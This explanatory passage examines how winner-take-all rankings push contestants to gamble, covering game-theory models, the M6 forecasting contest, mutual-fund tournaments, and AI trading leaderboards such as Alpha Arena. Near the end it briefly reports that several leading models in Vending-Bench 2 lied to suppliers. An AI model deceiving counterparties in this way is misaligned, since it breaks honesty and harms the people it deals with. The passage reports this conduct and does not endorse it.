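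Stress scenarios also depend on someone guessing what a crisis would look like, and data from normal times can mislead them. Lo found that an index of hedge funds investing in emerging-market shares had gained only 0.16 percent for each 1 percent rise in the S&P 500 but lost 1.49 percent for each 1 percent fall. Separate investments can start to fall together, too. In his model of a rare market-wide shock, two funds have a correlation of less than 0.01 overall and about 0.9 during the shock. An evaluator who relied on the overall figure would wrongly conclude that the two funds' losses had little to do with each other.

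Longer tests and repeated runs both make failure more likely to show up. Only 38 percent of martingale bettors would survive 1,000 cycles, though the survivors would nearly have doubled their money. Five runs of 100 cycles all succeed 61 percent of the time, and it takes 31 such runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. But an agent can make failure rarer by betting less. If it halves its first stake and allows an eleventh bet, it earns half as much per cycle and fails about half as often.

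Rare disasters take a long time to show up. Lo calculates that if an event has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, estimating that chance with a standard error of 1 percentage point would take 475 years of data.

Another approach is to require more growth than luck could plausibly produce. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) bases a test on the same $1/g$ limit. The test uses only the fund's total growth by the end, adjusted for interest and general market movements. A manager without skill has at most a 5 percent chance of multiplying the money by 20, however the manager hides the risk, so growth of that size is fairly strong evidence of skill. But a skilled manager who beats the market by 10 percent a year would need more than 31 years to pass, and one who beats it by 3 percent would need about 101.

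The test can be faster if the evaluator calculates what the same record would have earned with leverage, including the cost of insuring against losses larger than the fund. Foster and colleagues found this way that a manager without skill would have had at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the long record of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company. That figure applies only if the evaluator picked Berkshire in advance. If Berkshire was instead picked as the best of 500 stocks, the corrected figure is 47.5 percent.

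## Why does a winner-take-all ranking make contestants gamble?

A winner-take-all ranking rewards only first place, regardless of the winner's margin or the others' losses. An agent without an edge therefore has a reason to bet, even at odds slightly worse than fair, which it would not have under a mean-profit score.

### A contest between players without an edge

Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, worked out how people should play a contest in which nobody has any skill. Each player starts with the same balance, which then moves up and down at random. Players see only their own balance and decide when to stop, but a player whose balance reaches zero has to stop. Whoever stops at the highest balance wins the prize. Casino tournaments are similar. Players pay a fixed entry fee for a stack of chips, and the one with the most chips at the end takes the pot. Since there is only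 one prize, each player wants the best chance of winning it, so a cautious person should play exactly as a bold one does.

Suppose ten agents each have $10,000 and can make fair bets. If nine of them never bet, the tenth needs only $10,001 to win. It can reach that with probability 10,000/10,001 by risking its whole balance to gain one dollar, and martingale betting approximates this. Its rivals would then want to finish with $10,002, and so on. Any predictable final balance is easy to beat, so the agents have to be unpredictable. Seel and Strack looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching to another. Here it is a probability distribution of final balances.

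Let $n$ be the number of players, $x_0$ the starting balance and $F(x)$ the probability that a given player finishes with $x$ or less. Let $u(x)$ be the chance that a player who stops at $x$ wins the contest.

At fair odds, a player with balance $x$ can bet a small amount $d$ and is then equally likely to have $x+d$ or $x-d$. In equilibrium the player must be indifferent between making this bet and stopping. That puts $u(x)$ exactly halfway between $u(x-d)$ and $u(x+d)$, so the graph of $u$ is a straight line. The line starts at zero, because a player with no money beats nobody. It passes through $1/n$ at the starting balance, because equal players win equally often and stopping at once must be as good as any other plan. Therefore

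$$u(x) = \frac{x}{n x_0}$$

A player who stops at $x$ wins if all $n-1$ rivals finish lower, which has a probability of $F(x)^{n-1}$. Setting this equal to $u(x)$ gives

$$F(x) = \left(\frac{x}{n x_0}\right)^{1/(n-1)} \quad \text{for } 0 \le x \le n x_0$$

With two players, $F(x) = x/(2x_0)$, so every final balance between zero and twice the starting sum is equally likely. If both players start with $10,000, the rival's final balance is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20,000, and a player who stops at $10,000 wins half the time. A player who aims for $15,000 gets there with a probability of two thirds and then wins three quarters of the time, so the overall chance of winning is still one half. Staking everything on one even-money bet also wins half the time.

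To produce this distribution, a player can pick a random percentage between 0 and 100 and keep betting until the balance has risen or fallen by that much. Any kind of bet at fair odds will do, so a single lottery ticket with the right prizes would work as well as a month of trading. Nutz and Zhang (2021) point out in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* that a contest at fair odds is equivalent to one in which each player directly chooses any distribution of final balances whose mean is no higher than the starting balance.

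### What happens with ten players

With ten players, the formula gives each player a probability of $(1/10)^{1/9}$, or about 77 percent, of finishing below the starting balance. Half of all players finish with less than $10 \times (1/2)^9$, or about 2 percent, of the starting balance. The winner's balance is the highest of ten draws from the distribution and averages $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about 5.3, times the starting balance.

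| Players | Share finishing below $10,000 | Median final balance | Winner's average balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | $10,000 | $13,333 |
| 6 | 70% | $1,875 | $32,727 |
| 10 | 77% | $195 | $52,632 |
| 100 | 95% | almost $0 | $502,513 |

The mean final balance is $10,000 in every row because all the bets are fair. With more contestants, the money is concentrated among fewer of them. In a contest of ten, the typical winner appears to have multiplied its money several times, even though no contestant can predict anything.

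An agent that refuses to bet isn't at a disadvantage if all nine rivals follow the equilibrium. It beats all of them with probability $0.774^9$, or about one in ten, the same as every other agent. But this depends on the rivals gambling, because if several agents keep their $10,000, any other agent can beat all of them with a small, nearly certain gain.

Giving every player a small edge doesn't make them stop sooner. A player with such an edge who never stops has some chance of never going broke. Seel and Strack's equilibrium for $n$ players exists only if that chance is below $1/n$. If the chance is higher, a player can reach any balance with probability greater than $1/n$, so no balance is high enough to stop at. A real contest has a deadline, which the model leaves out.

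### Why slightly bad odds cost the most

When the odds are unfair, a player's expected loss is the average loss per minute multiplied by the expected number of minutes they play. If the odds are terrible, a high balance is so hard to reach that players stop almost immediately and lose little. If the odds are exactly fair, they may play for a long time but lose nothing on average. The expected loss is largest somewhere in between, where players still lose money on average but keep playing long enough for the losses to add up.

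The largest expected loss, calculated from Seel and Strack's formulas, is about 9 percent of the starting balance with two players and about 54 percent with ten. For ten players who start with $10,000 and bet $100 at a time, the loss peaks at an edge of roughly −1.6 percent per bet, a much smaller disadvantage than the 5.3 percent margin in the football betting test. Someone who runs such a contest with their own money could therefore lose more if the odds improved slightly. Seel and Strack note that paying players in proportion to their final balance would avoid the problem, because players without an edge would stop at once.

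### A test with 240 students

Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, had 240 students at Maastricht University play the two-player version. Each student's balance started at 15 points and moved up or down by one point every quarter of a second, for at most 90 seconds. The students knew the chance of an upward step, which was 49.6, 47 or 33.75 percent depending on the group. They could stop at any time or set limits at which the computer would stop for them. The student with the higher final balance won a prize worth €1.50.

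Every student played ten rounds against rivals and ten rounds alone. Half started with the rounds against rivals and half with the solo rounds. In the solo rounds, the final balance determined the chance of winning the same prize, so stopping with 15 points gave a 15 in 30 chance and stopping with 20 gave a 20 in 30 chance. Since the balance fell on average, the best solo strategy was to stop immediately. The table shows averages from the last five rounds of each kind.

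| Chance of an upward step | Predicted balance in contest | Actual balance in contest | Actual balance alone (prediction: 15) | Didn't stop at once: contest / alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 14.54 | 14.69 | 14.24 | 96% / 95% |
| 47% | 13.71 | 12.86 | 12.73 | 82% / 79% |
| 33.75% | 14.53 | 14.70 | 14.36 | 26% / 36% |

The contest results fit the theory fairly well. Most students gambled when the odds were only slightly or moderately bad, and the group in the middle lost the most. That group lost 2.1 points on average instead of the predicted 1.3, because its members played for too long. At a loss of 0.24 points per second, the predicted loss corresponds to 5.4 seconds of play, while the students averaged 8.8. (The paper gives a predicted time of 10.75 seconds, but this appears to be double the correct figure, since a player would lose 2.6 points on average in that time.)

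Students gambled almost as much in the solo rounds, even though each extra second lowered their chance of the prize, so the contest results can't show that the ranking caused the gambling. In the group with the worst odds, competition even seemed to make students more careful, since fewer of them kept playing in the contest than alone.

There is some evidence of a contest effect in the middle group. Among its students who played the contest rounds first, the share who kept playing was 12.5 percentage points higher in the contest than in the later solo rounds. Among those who played alone first, the share was 7 percentage points lower in the contest, a difference that could easily be chance. Students in this group were also more likely to gamble after meeting an opponent who had finished above 15 points, and less likely after meeting one who had stopped at once. In the contest, but not in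 the solo rounds, their final balances were skewed towards frequent small gains and occasional large losses, as the theory predicts.

Embrey and colleagues suggest that students enjoyed gambling, though less so over time, and reasoned short-sightedly about their opponents. They chose this explanation after seeing the data and warn against reading too much into it.

### Does a ranking also discourage effort?

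In Seel and Strack's model, the players can't improve their expected results. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, considered a contest in which they can, but only by working harder, while they can add risk without any extra effort. In equilibrium, the players take as much risk as possible and make very little effort.

Contestants gamble because luck makes effort less useful for winning. Suppose an agent is level with its only rival but could raise its expected profit by $100 through careful research. If luck typically moves the gap between them by $100 (one standard deviation of a bell curve), the research raises its chance of winning from 50 to 84 percent. If luck moves the gap by $1,000, the chance rises only to 54 percent, and at $10,000 it barely changes. Both contestants benefit from the extra luck because each still wins half the time without having to do the research,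 but the organiser gets careless work and a nearly random result.

This effect depends on the contestants seeing themselves as equals. In *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), two players who each wrongly believe they are the better one may take less risk than rational players would, because each thinks more luck would only help the other.

The effect of a winner-take-all prize on effort also depends on what kinds of risk players can take. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) models players who choose their effort and then add any gamble that leaves their average output unchanged and never takes output below zero. In this model, a winner-take-all prize produces more effort than any other way of dividing the same prize money among the ranks. Judging only from the two models, I think the limit at zero explains the difference,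 because a player who wants a bigger chance of a very high result has to raise their average output to get it.

The straight line $u(x) = x/(n x_0)$ shows roughly how much effort helps in such a contest. With ten players who start at $10,000, each extra $1,000 of expected balance adds one percentage point to a player's chance of coming first, however wildly the others gamble. So effort always helps, but not much. An agent skilled enough to double its money before it starts gambling would still come first only 20 percent of the time. Tests in which a bankroll can't fall below zero resemble this model more than Hvide's. Kim and colleagues add that an organiser who dislikes widely varying results may still prefer to share out the prizes.

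### Leaders and followers

Contestants who can see the standings have another reason to change how much risk they take. Suppose one agent leads another by $2,000 with a week to go, and luck typically moves the gap by $1,000 in a week. The follower has about a 2 percent chance of catching up. If it makes larger bets, so that luck typically moves the gap by $4,000, its chance rises to 31 percent. Even if the larger bets lower its expected profit by $1,000, its chance is still 23 percent. The leader has the opposite incentive, because a less predictable final week puts its lead at risk.

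*Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) proves a version of this for two players who watch each other and continually choose how variable their progress is, but can't change its average. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. When the gap is smaller, both may take risks.

In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), the risky option can change the average return as well. Two players pay a running cost to stay in a race that ends at a random moment, when whoever is ahead takes the prize. At each moment, a player can advance steadily, take a risky move or drop out. The player who is behind always takes the risky move, however poor its average return, until they fall too far behind and drop out.

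The leader's choice does depend on the risky move's average return. The leader never takes the risky move if it is no better on average than steady progress, and always takes it if it is much better. If it is only somewhat better, the leader takes it when the follower is close to giving up. A lucky jump would then drive the follower out and secure the prize, while an unlucky one would probably still leave the leader well ahead.

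An agent that is behind also benefits from holding different coins from the leader. If both hold the same coins, their balances rise and fall together and the gap between them hardly changes. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, shows that the player behind will choose a less promising path than the leader's to make their results less closely linked. On average, this increases the leader's advantage.

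When the players can't see each other's balances, leaders gamble too. Seel and Strack solved a two-player contest in which one player starts with more money. Suppose the leader has $10,000, the follower has $8,000, and the bets are fair. If the leader kept the $10,000, the follower could aim for $10,001 and win almost 80 percent of the time. The leader therefore gambles as it would in an equal contest, and its final balance is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $20,000. The follower first bets until it either reaches $10,000, which it does 80 percent of the time, or goes broke. If it reaches $10,000, it then gambles the same way as the leader, so it wins 40 percent of the contests overall.

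The empirical evidence is also mixed. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reviews studies in which contestants who are behind usually take more risk than those ahead, but it also cites a study of mutual funds in which the leading managers took more risk.

### Two investors with an edge

A result from 1980 seems to point the other way. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover, reprinted 2011) considers two investors who start with equal capital, have access to the same investments and want only to finish ahead of each other. The best strategy is to first exchange the starting capital for a random amount, equally likely to be anything between zero and twice that capital. The investor then puts this amount into the portfolio with the highest expected log growth, which is the portfolio given by Kelly's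 rule.

The 60 percent coin shows why the second step works. A Kelly bettor stakes 20 percent, which multiplies the bankroll by 1.2 after a win and by 0.8 after a loss. A rival who stakes a fraction $f$ on the same toss multiplies theirs by $1+f$ or $1-f$. The rival's bankroll divided by the Kelly bettor's then has an average of

$$0.6 \times \frac{1+f}{1.2} + 0.4 \times \frac{1-f}{0.8} = 1$$

whatever $f$ is. Measured against a Kelly bettor, then, every other stake is just a fair bet.

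The random starting amount is necessary because a fair bet can still win more than half the time. Without it, a rival can stake 21 percent on a single toss and finish ahead of the Kelly bettor whenever the toss wins, which is 60 percent of the time. With it, a rival whose relative bankroll is $R$ wins only if $R$ exceeds a random number between 0 and 2, and the chance of that is at most $R/2$. Since $R$ averages no more than 1, the rival wins at most half the time. *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988) shows that the same strategy remains optimal over many rounds, even when the investors can watch each other's progress.

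In this contest, wanting to win adds a large gamble unrelated to the investor's edge, but it doesn't distort how the investor uses that edge. In that first step, the investor has a one-in-four chance of losing more than half the capital. The step also lowers expected log growth by about 0.31, roughly the growth a Kelly bettor expects from 15 tosses of the 60 percent coin.

### Why larger fields are different

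For two players at fair odds, Bell and Cover's first step is the same as Seel and Strack's equilibrium. When ten players have access to the same investments, there is still an equilibrium in which everyone gambles first and then follows Kelly's rule. But the first step is now the ten-player gamble, which leaves half the players with less than 2 percent of their money. They will rarely recover that loss through what they earn afterwards with their edge.

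With two players, the equilibrium strategy wins at least half the time whatever the rival does. With three, there is no similar guarantee, because the strategy wins a third of the time if both rivals use it too but can win less often if they don't. If one rival never bets and the other stakes everything on a one-in-three chance of tripling its money, the equilibrium strategy wins only 28 percent of the time.

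Kelly's rule can also be the wrong choice for a player who is better than the rest. Suppose one agent has ten tosses of the 60 percent coin, while its rivals have no edge and play the equilibrium strategy for a contest of equals. Against one rival, the agent wins 64 percent of contests if it stakes 20 percent of its bankroll on each toss, as Kelly's rule prescribes, and 56 percent if it stakes 40 percent. Against nine rivals, it wins 14.8 percent of contests with the 20 percent stake and 19.5 percent with the 40 percent stake, even though the larger stake usually loses money.

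The difference comes from how much money helps the agent win. A single rival never finishes with more than $20,000, so making more than that doesn't help. With nine rivals, every extra dollar up to $100,000 improves the agent's chance of coming first by the same amount, so up to that limit a winner-take-all contest rewards the agent in the same way as a mean-profit score.

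## What happened in trading tournaments between people?

The M6 competition, a public forecasting and investing contest, ran from March 2022 to February 2023. It ranked investors by a risk-adjusted score instead of profit, so it is a good test of whether such a score removes the incentive to gamble that a ranking creates.

### How M6 worked

Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), who organised the contest, set out its rules in *The M6 forecasting competition*. Teams could invest in 100 assets: the shares of 50 large American companies and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share. In each of twelve four-week rounds, a team could submit a portfolio and a forecast of how the assets would perform relative to one another. A portfolio could contain long positions, which gain when a price rises, and short positions, which gain when it falls.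 The positions had to add up to between 25 and 100 percent of the team's imaginary money, so teams could not use leverage or stay out of the market completely. If a team submitted nothing new, its old entry stayed in force.

The investment score was the team's total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}{s}$$

Here $r_t$ is the log return on day $t$ (the logarithm of one plus the return), $s$ is the standard deviation of these daily returns, and $n$ is the number of trading days, 238 over the whole contest. This is essentially a Sharpe ratio with the risk-free rate set to zero. The scores look large because the formula divides a year's return by a single day's standard deviation. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) converted them to ordinary annual Sharpe ratios, and the highest score,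 32.9, became 2.58.

The $300,000 in prizes depended almost entirely on rank. The top three teams each quarter and the top five over the year won money for forecasting, for investing, and for a combined ranking that averaged the two. A public leaderboard showed every team's score each day, but not the portfolios.

Of the 163 teams that competed for the full year, 58 percent lost money. Only 47 scored higher than the benchmark, a portfolio with equal amounts of all 100 assets, which gained 0.5 percent. No team beat the benchmark in all twelve rounds, but one beat it in eleven. Some teams did not try hard. Thirty-nine submitted a single entry at the start and never changed it, and 15 held exactly the same portfolio as the benchmark.

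### What the score prevented

M6's score removed the incentive for oversized bets. If a team doubles all its positions, its return and standard deviation both double, so the score stays about the same. Nine of the ten best investors had portfolios significantly less volatile than the benchmark.

The score even favoured small positions slightly, because the log growth lost to volatility rises with the square of the position, as it does with leverage. Suppose a portfolio has an average daily return of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$ when the team invests all its money. If the team invests only a share $a$, the average log return is about $am - a^2s^2/2$ and the standard deviation is $as$, so each day adds about

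$$\frac{m}{s} - \frac{as}{2}$$

to the score. With a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, cutting $a$ from 100 to 25 percent adds about 0.075 points per round. Filip Staněk, an economist who won M6's combined ranking, noticed this advantage and kept his positions at the 25 percent minimum all year. He put the gain at about 0.07 points per round, or less than one point over the contest.

Luck mattered far more. If a team has no skill and its daily returns average zero with standard deviation $s$, the sum of $n$ returns has a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt n$. The score divides this sum by $s$, so the score's standard deviation is about $\sqrt n$, or about 15 points over 238 days. This is true for both cautious and reckless portfolios, so a team could not make its score more variable by taking bigger risks. But it could choose a portfolio whose random gains and losses would differ from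 everyone else's.

### Were the best investors skilled?

Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether the teams' results were consistent with every team having the same expected score. The standard test didn't work for so many teams over so short a period, and it wrongly found differences in every simulated contest where no team was better than any other. He therefore recalibrated it by randomly reversing teams' real portfolios in each round, turning long positions into short ones and vice versa. This makes every team's expected score zero, so any differences between teams are due to chance.

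The recalibrated test gave a p-value of 0.926. If all the teams had been equally good, differences at least as large as those observed would have appeared about 93 percent of the time.

Extreme scores were also easy to produce by chance. Staněk used the actual prices to simulate contests in which 163 teams each picked a random portfolio of 38 long and 33 short positions every round. A team needed an average of 29.8 points to be in the top 1 percent of these simulated contests, compared with 26.2 points in the real one.

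A year is too short to reveal much skill, so these results don't prove that every team lacked it. In a separate simulation, Staněk gave one team enough foresight to earn an expected score nearly twice the market's, but the team reached the top ten only 14.6 percent of the time.

Schneider and colleagues estimated each team's alpha, the part of its return left after removing what its exposure to general market movements would have earned. A joint test strongly rejected the hypothesis that every alpha was zero (p < 0.0001), which seems to contradict Staněk's result. But one nonzero alpha, even a negative one, is enough to make that hypothesis false. When they compared the teams with seven market indices, 12 of the 163 alphas were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and 11 of those were negative. Chance alone would produce about eight significant alphas, roughly half of them positive.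 The joint test may also be unreliable with so many teams and so few days, as the standard version of Staněk's test was. If it did detect something real, the individual results suggest that some teams were unusually bad, not that the winners were unusually good.

Good forecasting didn't explain the investment results either. Makridakis and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between forecasting and investment scores, and the best forecasters tended to have relatively inefficient portfolios.

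### Why it helps to be different

A team that was behind in M6 could gain by holding different positions from the leader, just as a trading agent can by holding different coins. Suppose two teams' scores each have a standard deviation of $d$ from luck, and their correlation is $\rho$, which is 1 if they always move together and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. The standard deviation of the gap between them is

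$$d\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

For example, suppose a team is 10 points behind the leader with one round left. A round has about 20 trading days, so luck typically moves each score by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 points. The leader's portfolio has a correlation of 0.8 with the market. If the follower buys the whole market, the gap has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the follower has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching up. If the follower shorts the whole market instead, its correlation with the leader becomes −0.8, and the standard deviation of the gap rises to 8.5 points. The chance of catching up is about 12 percent, ignoring any difference in expected returns.

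Shorting the market is normally a bad investment because prices tend to rise in the long run. But the follower gets nothing for finishing behind the leader, even with a respectable result.

Staněk worked out how a team should use short positions if it cared only about finishing first. He started with the last round and calculated, for each possible gap to the leader, which share of short positions gave the best chance of winning. He used those chances to find the best share for the eleventh round, then worked back to the first round in the same way.

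Under the resulting strategy, a team starts with mostly short positions to separate itself from its rivals, most of which hold long ones. If it gets ahead or roughly level, it switches to mostly long positions, so that its score rises and falls with those of the teams that could overtake it. If it falls far behind, or time is running out, it goes back to shorting. A team could tell from the leaderboard alone that most others held long positions, because their scores usually had the same sign as the benchmark's.

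Staněk then simulated 100,000 contests in which one team played against 162 rivals with random portfolios that leaned slightly towards long positions.

| The team's portfolio | Expected score | Chance of first place | Chance of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, like its rivals' | 2.96 | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| Equal amounts of all 100 assets | 6.37 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Chosen with some ability to predict returns | 11.76 | 1.5% | 14.6% |
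| Short positions adjusted to rank | −6.78 | 1.9% | 8.8% |

The rank-based strategy has the worst expected score but the best chance of coming first. It is three times as likely to win as a random team and slightly more likely than the team with real skill. It also finishes at the very bottom of the leaderboard unusually often. The equal-weighted portfolio has more than twice the expected score of a random one but wins only about a sixth as often, because its rivals usually do well in its good years too.

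When Staněk replaced the simulated rivals and prices with samples from the real contest, the strategy's chance of first place rose to 5.9 percent, against 0.6 percent for a typical team. He attributes the improvement to the poor market returns during M6, which made shorting less costly than in an average year. The real portfolios were also about 74 percent long, compared with 54 percent in the simulation, so a short portfolio would have differed more from its rivals.

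A risk-adjusted score doesn't remove an incentive created by ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation stopped teams from gaining by making bigger bets, but they could still gain by betting differently from other teams. If the organisers had paid each team in proportion to its score, the strategy in the last row of the table would have been the worst of the four.

### How the winner played

In *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (2024), Staněk describes his own contest entry. His model finished fourth in the forecasting part of the contest, but it mostly predicted which assets would move a lot, not whether they would go up or down. Before the contest, he tried several ways of turning the forecasts into profitable portfolios, but none worked on past data. Since he had no edge as an investor, he decided to use his portfolio to improve his chances in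 the combined ranking.

In the first four rounds he held all 100 assets long. By the fifth, small positions alone clearly wouldn't get him a top rank, so for three rounds he shorted ten assets, picked with the help of his forecasts. Those picks did no better than random ones. His standing kept getting worse, and in the eighth round he shorted everything.

The benchmark then lost about 7 percent in that round and scored −4.8, so a portfolio short in every asset would have scored about +4.8. After climbing the leaderboard, Staněk went back to holding every asset long for the last four rounds, to reduce the risk that a rival would overtake him. The benchmark gained about 11 percent in the ninth round. He finished sixth in the investment ranking and first in the combined one.

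Staněk calls the approach "martingale-like risk-taking" and attributes his final rank mainly to chance. He estimates that adjusting the short positions raised his probability of finishing in the top 20 investors from 12 percent to 19 percent at best. A top-20 finish would have been enough for the combined title. If prices had risen in the eighth round, the same decision would have lowered his rank further.

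Others also played for rank. Miguel Perez Michaus, who came a close second in the combined ranking, wrote that he increased and reduced risk to maximise his chances of winning the prize. Shrish, as another entrant called himself or herself, won the forecasting prize for the last quarter and protected a good score by submitting the benchmark forecast for the final month.

### Did short positions help other teams?

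*M6 investment challenge* (Staněk, 2025), the published version of Staněk's analysis, reports that teams in the real contest with an above-average share of short positions were more than eight times as likely to secure a top rank. In the earlier version, 10.8 percent of the teams with a below-median share of long positions finished in the year's top ten, compared with 1.3 percent of the rest. The first group therefore took nine of the ten places. Teams with an above-median share of long positions took only one of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year.

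Some of this difference comes from the teams that had copied the benchmark, which held only long positions and had no chance of a top place. Leaving them out would only lower the ratio from about eight to about seven. A falling market doesn't explain the difference either, since teams with more short positions also did better in the last quarter, when the benchmark rose strongly.

Teams with many short positions were overrepresented at the bottom of the leaderboard as well as the top. We would expect this if shorting mainly moved teams away from the crowd, and it counts against the explanation that skilled investors simply short more. Staněk stresses that the pattern shows only that teams could have benefited from playing strategically, not that they did so on purpose.

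Schneider and colleagues came to a similar view of short positions by comparing the teams with random portfolios. Each portfolio held ten of the 100 assets in equal amounts, with a new selection every round. They simulated 1,000 portfolios with only long positions, 1,000 with only short ones, and 1,000 in which each position was equally likely to be long or short.

| | Average final value of $100 | Average correlation with one another |
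|---|---|---|
| Random, long only | $100.67 | 0.87 |
| Random, short only | $96.03 | 0.87 |
| Random, long and short | $99.59 | 0.14 |
| M6 teams | $97.60 | 0.41 |

The correlations ignore whether two portfolios moved in the same or opposite directions. The average team did worse than two of the three kinds of random portfolio. No long-only or short-only portfolio matched the winners' Sharpe ratios, which were above 2. Only the mixed portfolios had a wide enough range of results to do so, even though they made slightly less money on average than the long-only ones. The mixed portfolios had little in common with one another, so some did very well while others did very badly.

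Schneider and colleagues also calculated how an investor would have done by dividing money equally each month among the ten teams with the highest returns in the previous month. An initial $100 became $87.46. Backing the ten worst teams instead turned $100 into $106.95. The result gives no sign that the leaders had a lasting advantage. But one year of data can't show that losers are generally the better choice, and the market changed direction several times, which would hurt anyone who followed the previous month's winners.

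### Fund managers at mid-year

Professional fund managers compete in a similar way every year, for much larger sums. A mutual fund pools money from the public, and its manager usually earns more when the fund grows. A disproportionate share of new money goes to the funds with the best results in a calendar year, and a mediocre fund gains little from a small improvement. A manager who is behind in June therefore has a reason to take more risk in the second half of the year.

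Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this behaviour in 334 growth-oriented American funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility more than funds that were winning, and the difference grew over the years as investors paid more attention to performance.

Later researchers disagreed about whether the effect was real. Monthly data provide only six returns per half-year for estimating a fund's volatility. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used daily returns instead, and the effect disappeared. He concluded that the effect came from a bias in the monthly estimates, which arises because a fund's returns on consecutive days are related.

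Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified another problem. Sorting funds by their results in the first half of the year also partly sorts them by risk. In a rising market, for instance, a fund taking unusually high risk is more likely to be among the winners. Its risk will probably return to normal later, so it will seem to be protecting its lead even if the manager made no such decision. After correcting for this, Schwarz found that managers who were behind did increase their risk.

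In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) argue that researchers had focused on the followers when they should have been studying the leaders. In their model, every manager starts by taking as much risk as possible. In the final period, all of them still do except the leader, who plays safe only if far enough ahead.

The size of the lead matters when there are many rivals. Suppose ten funds compete, and luck typically moves the result of a fund taking full risk by 10 percentage points by year-end. One fund leads the other nine, who are level, by 5 points. If the leader takes no more risk, each rival has a 31 percent chance of overtaking it, and all nine fail only about 4 percent of the time. If the leader also takes full risk, it wins about 20 percent of the time. With a 20-point lead, it wins 81 percent of the time by taking no more risk and about 67 percent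 by taking full risk. A leader with only one rival should take no more risk with either lead.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on daily data from 1999 to 2022. They treated the top fifth of funds at the end of June as leaders and compared them with funds in the middle. The leaders reduced their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to the middle group, and the funds with the largest leads reduced it most. But the funds at the bottom also reduced their volatility, by 0.34 points, which the model doesn't predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that the managers of these funds may have feared losing their jobs.

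If leaders cut their risk, followers will seem to have raised theirs by comparison, so the finding of Brown, Harlow and Starks could mean either that followers took more risk or that leaders took less. In the newer data, however, the leaders reduced their volatility by only 0.08 points more than the funds at the bottom. These studies are good evidence that fund managers respond to their position, but weak evidence that those who fall behind start to gamble.

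### Experiments on rank and risk

An experiment can separate the effect of a ranking from fear of dismissal and the other pressures on a real manager. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) had 657 finance professionals and 432 students make investment decisions. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they saw a ranking, whether or not their pay depended on their rank. Students took more risk only when a high rank earned them money.

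An early version of the study (2016), with 204 professionals, found that anonymous rankings had this effect and that paying people for their rank didn't strengthen it. Kirchler and colleagues attributed the extra risk-taking to a desire for a positive self-image. Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues followed up in *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (2019), testing 864 students and 330 professionals to see whether publicly announcing the winners or losers changed how much risk they took. The announcements had little effect on the professionals, because those who were behind were already taking more risk for their own satisfaction.

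People also change the kind of risk they take depending on whether they are ahead or behind. In an experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler (2014), which Staněk and Schneider et al. both cite, participants who were behind preferred assets with a small chance of a very large gain. Those who were ahead preferred assets that usually protected their lead by making small gains but occasionally lost a lot. Staněk looked for the same preferences in M6 and found no sign that the top teams had favoured assets with lopsided returns.

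Participants in the experiment by Dijk and colleagues behaved this way just as much when a high rank earned no money. Staněk therefore doubts that dividing M6's prizes more evenly would have stopped people from playing for rank.

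## What have profit leaderboards for AI agents rewarded so far?

M6 barred leverage and divided each team's return by its volatility. Alpha Arena, Nof1's trading contest between AI models, allowed leverage and did not adjust returns for volatility, and its results look mostly like luck. In Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending business, the leading models seem by contrast to have earned their money by running the business well, though several of them also lied to suppliers.

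### Alpha Arena's first season

Nof1 ran the first season from 17 October to 3 November 2025. Two Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max) and four American ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4) each started with $10,000 and traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts rise and fall in value with a coin's price, have no expiry date and allow leverage. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices and the state of its account, and could then buy, sell short, hold or close a position.

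Nof1 told the models to maximise profit. Each time it prompted them, it also showed them their Sharpe ratio to temper risky behaviour, but it ranked them by their final account balance. In the Claude trade that Nof1 published, the ratio in the prompt was 0.018 at the start and 0.026 near the end, and Claude's published reasoning doesn't mention it either time.

Claude opened that bitcoin position at 20x leverage. It also held XRP and later bought ether. Near the end of the trade, its three positions were worth about $91,200, or 7.4 times the value of its account. A 10 percent fall in all three coins would have cost it about three quarters of its money, unless its automatic exits had closed the positions first.

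Whether this trade was gambling depends on how well Claude could predict the price. Claude set an exit at $106,361 and a target of $111,000, risking about $1,030, a tenth of its account, to make about $1,840. If the price moved at random, it would reach the target first about 36 percent of the time, and the trade would break even on average. Kelly's rule would justify risking a tenth of the account only if that chance was at least 42 percent. Claude put its confidence at 72 percent, and if that was accurate, the stake was cautious. But Nof1 found that models' reported confidence seemed unrelated to how well they traded.

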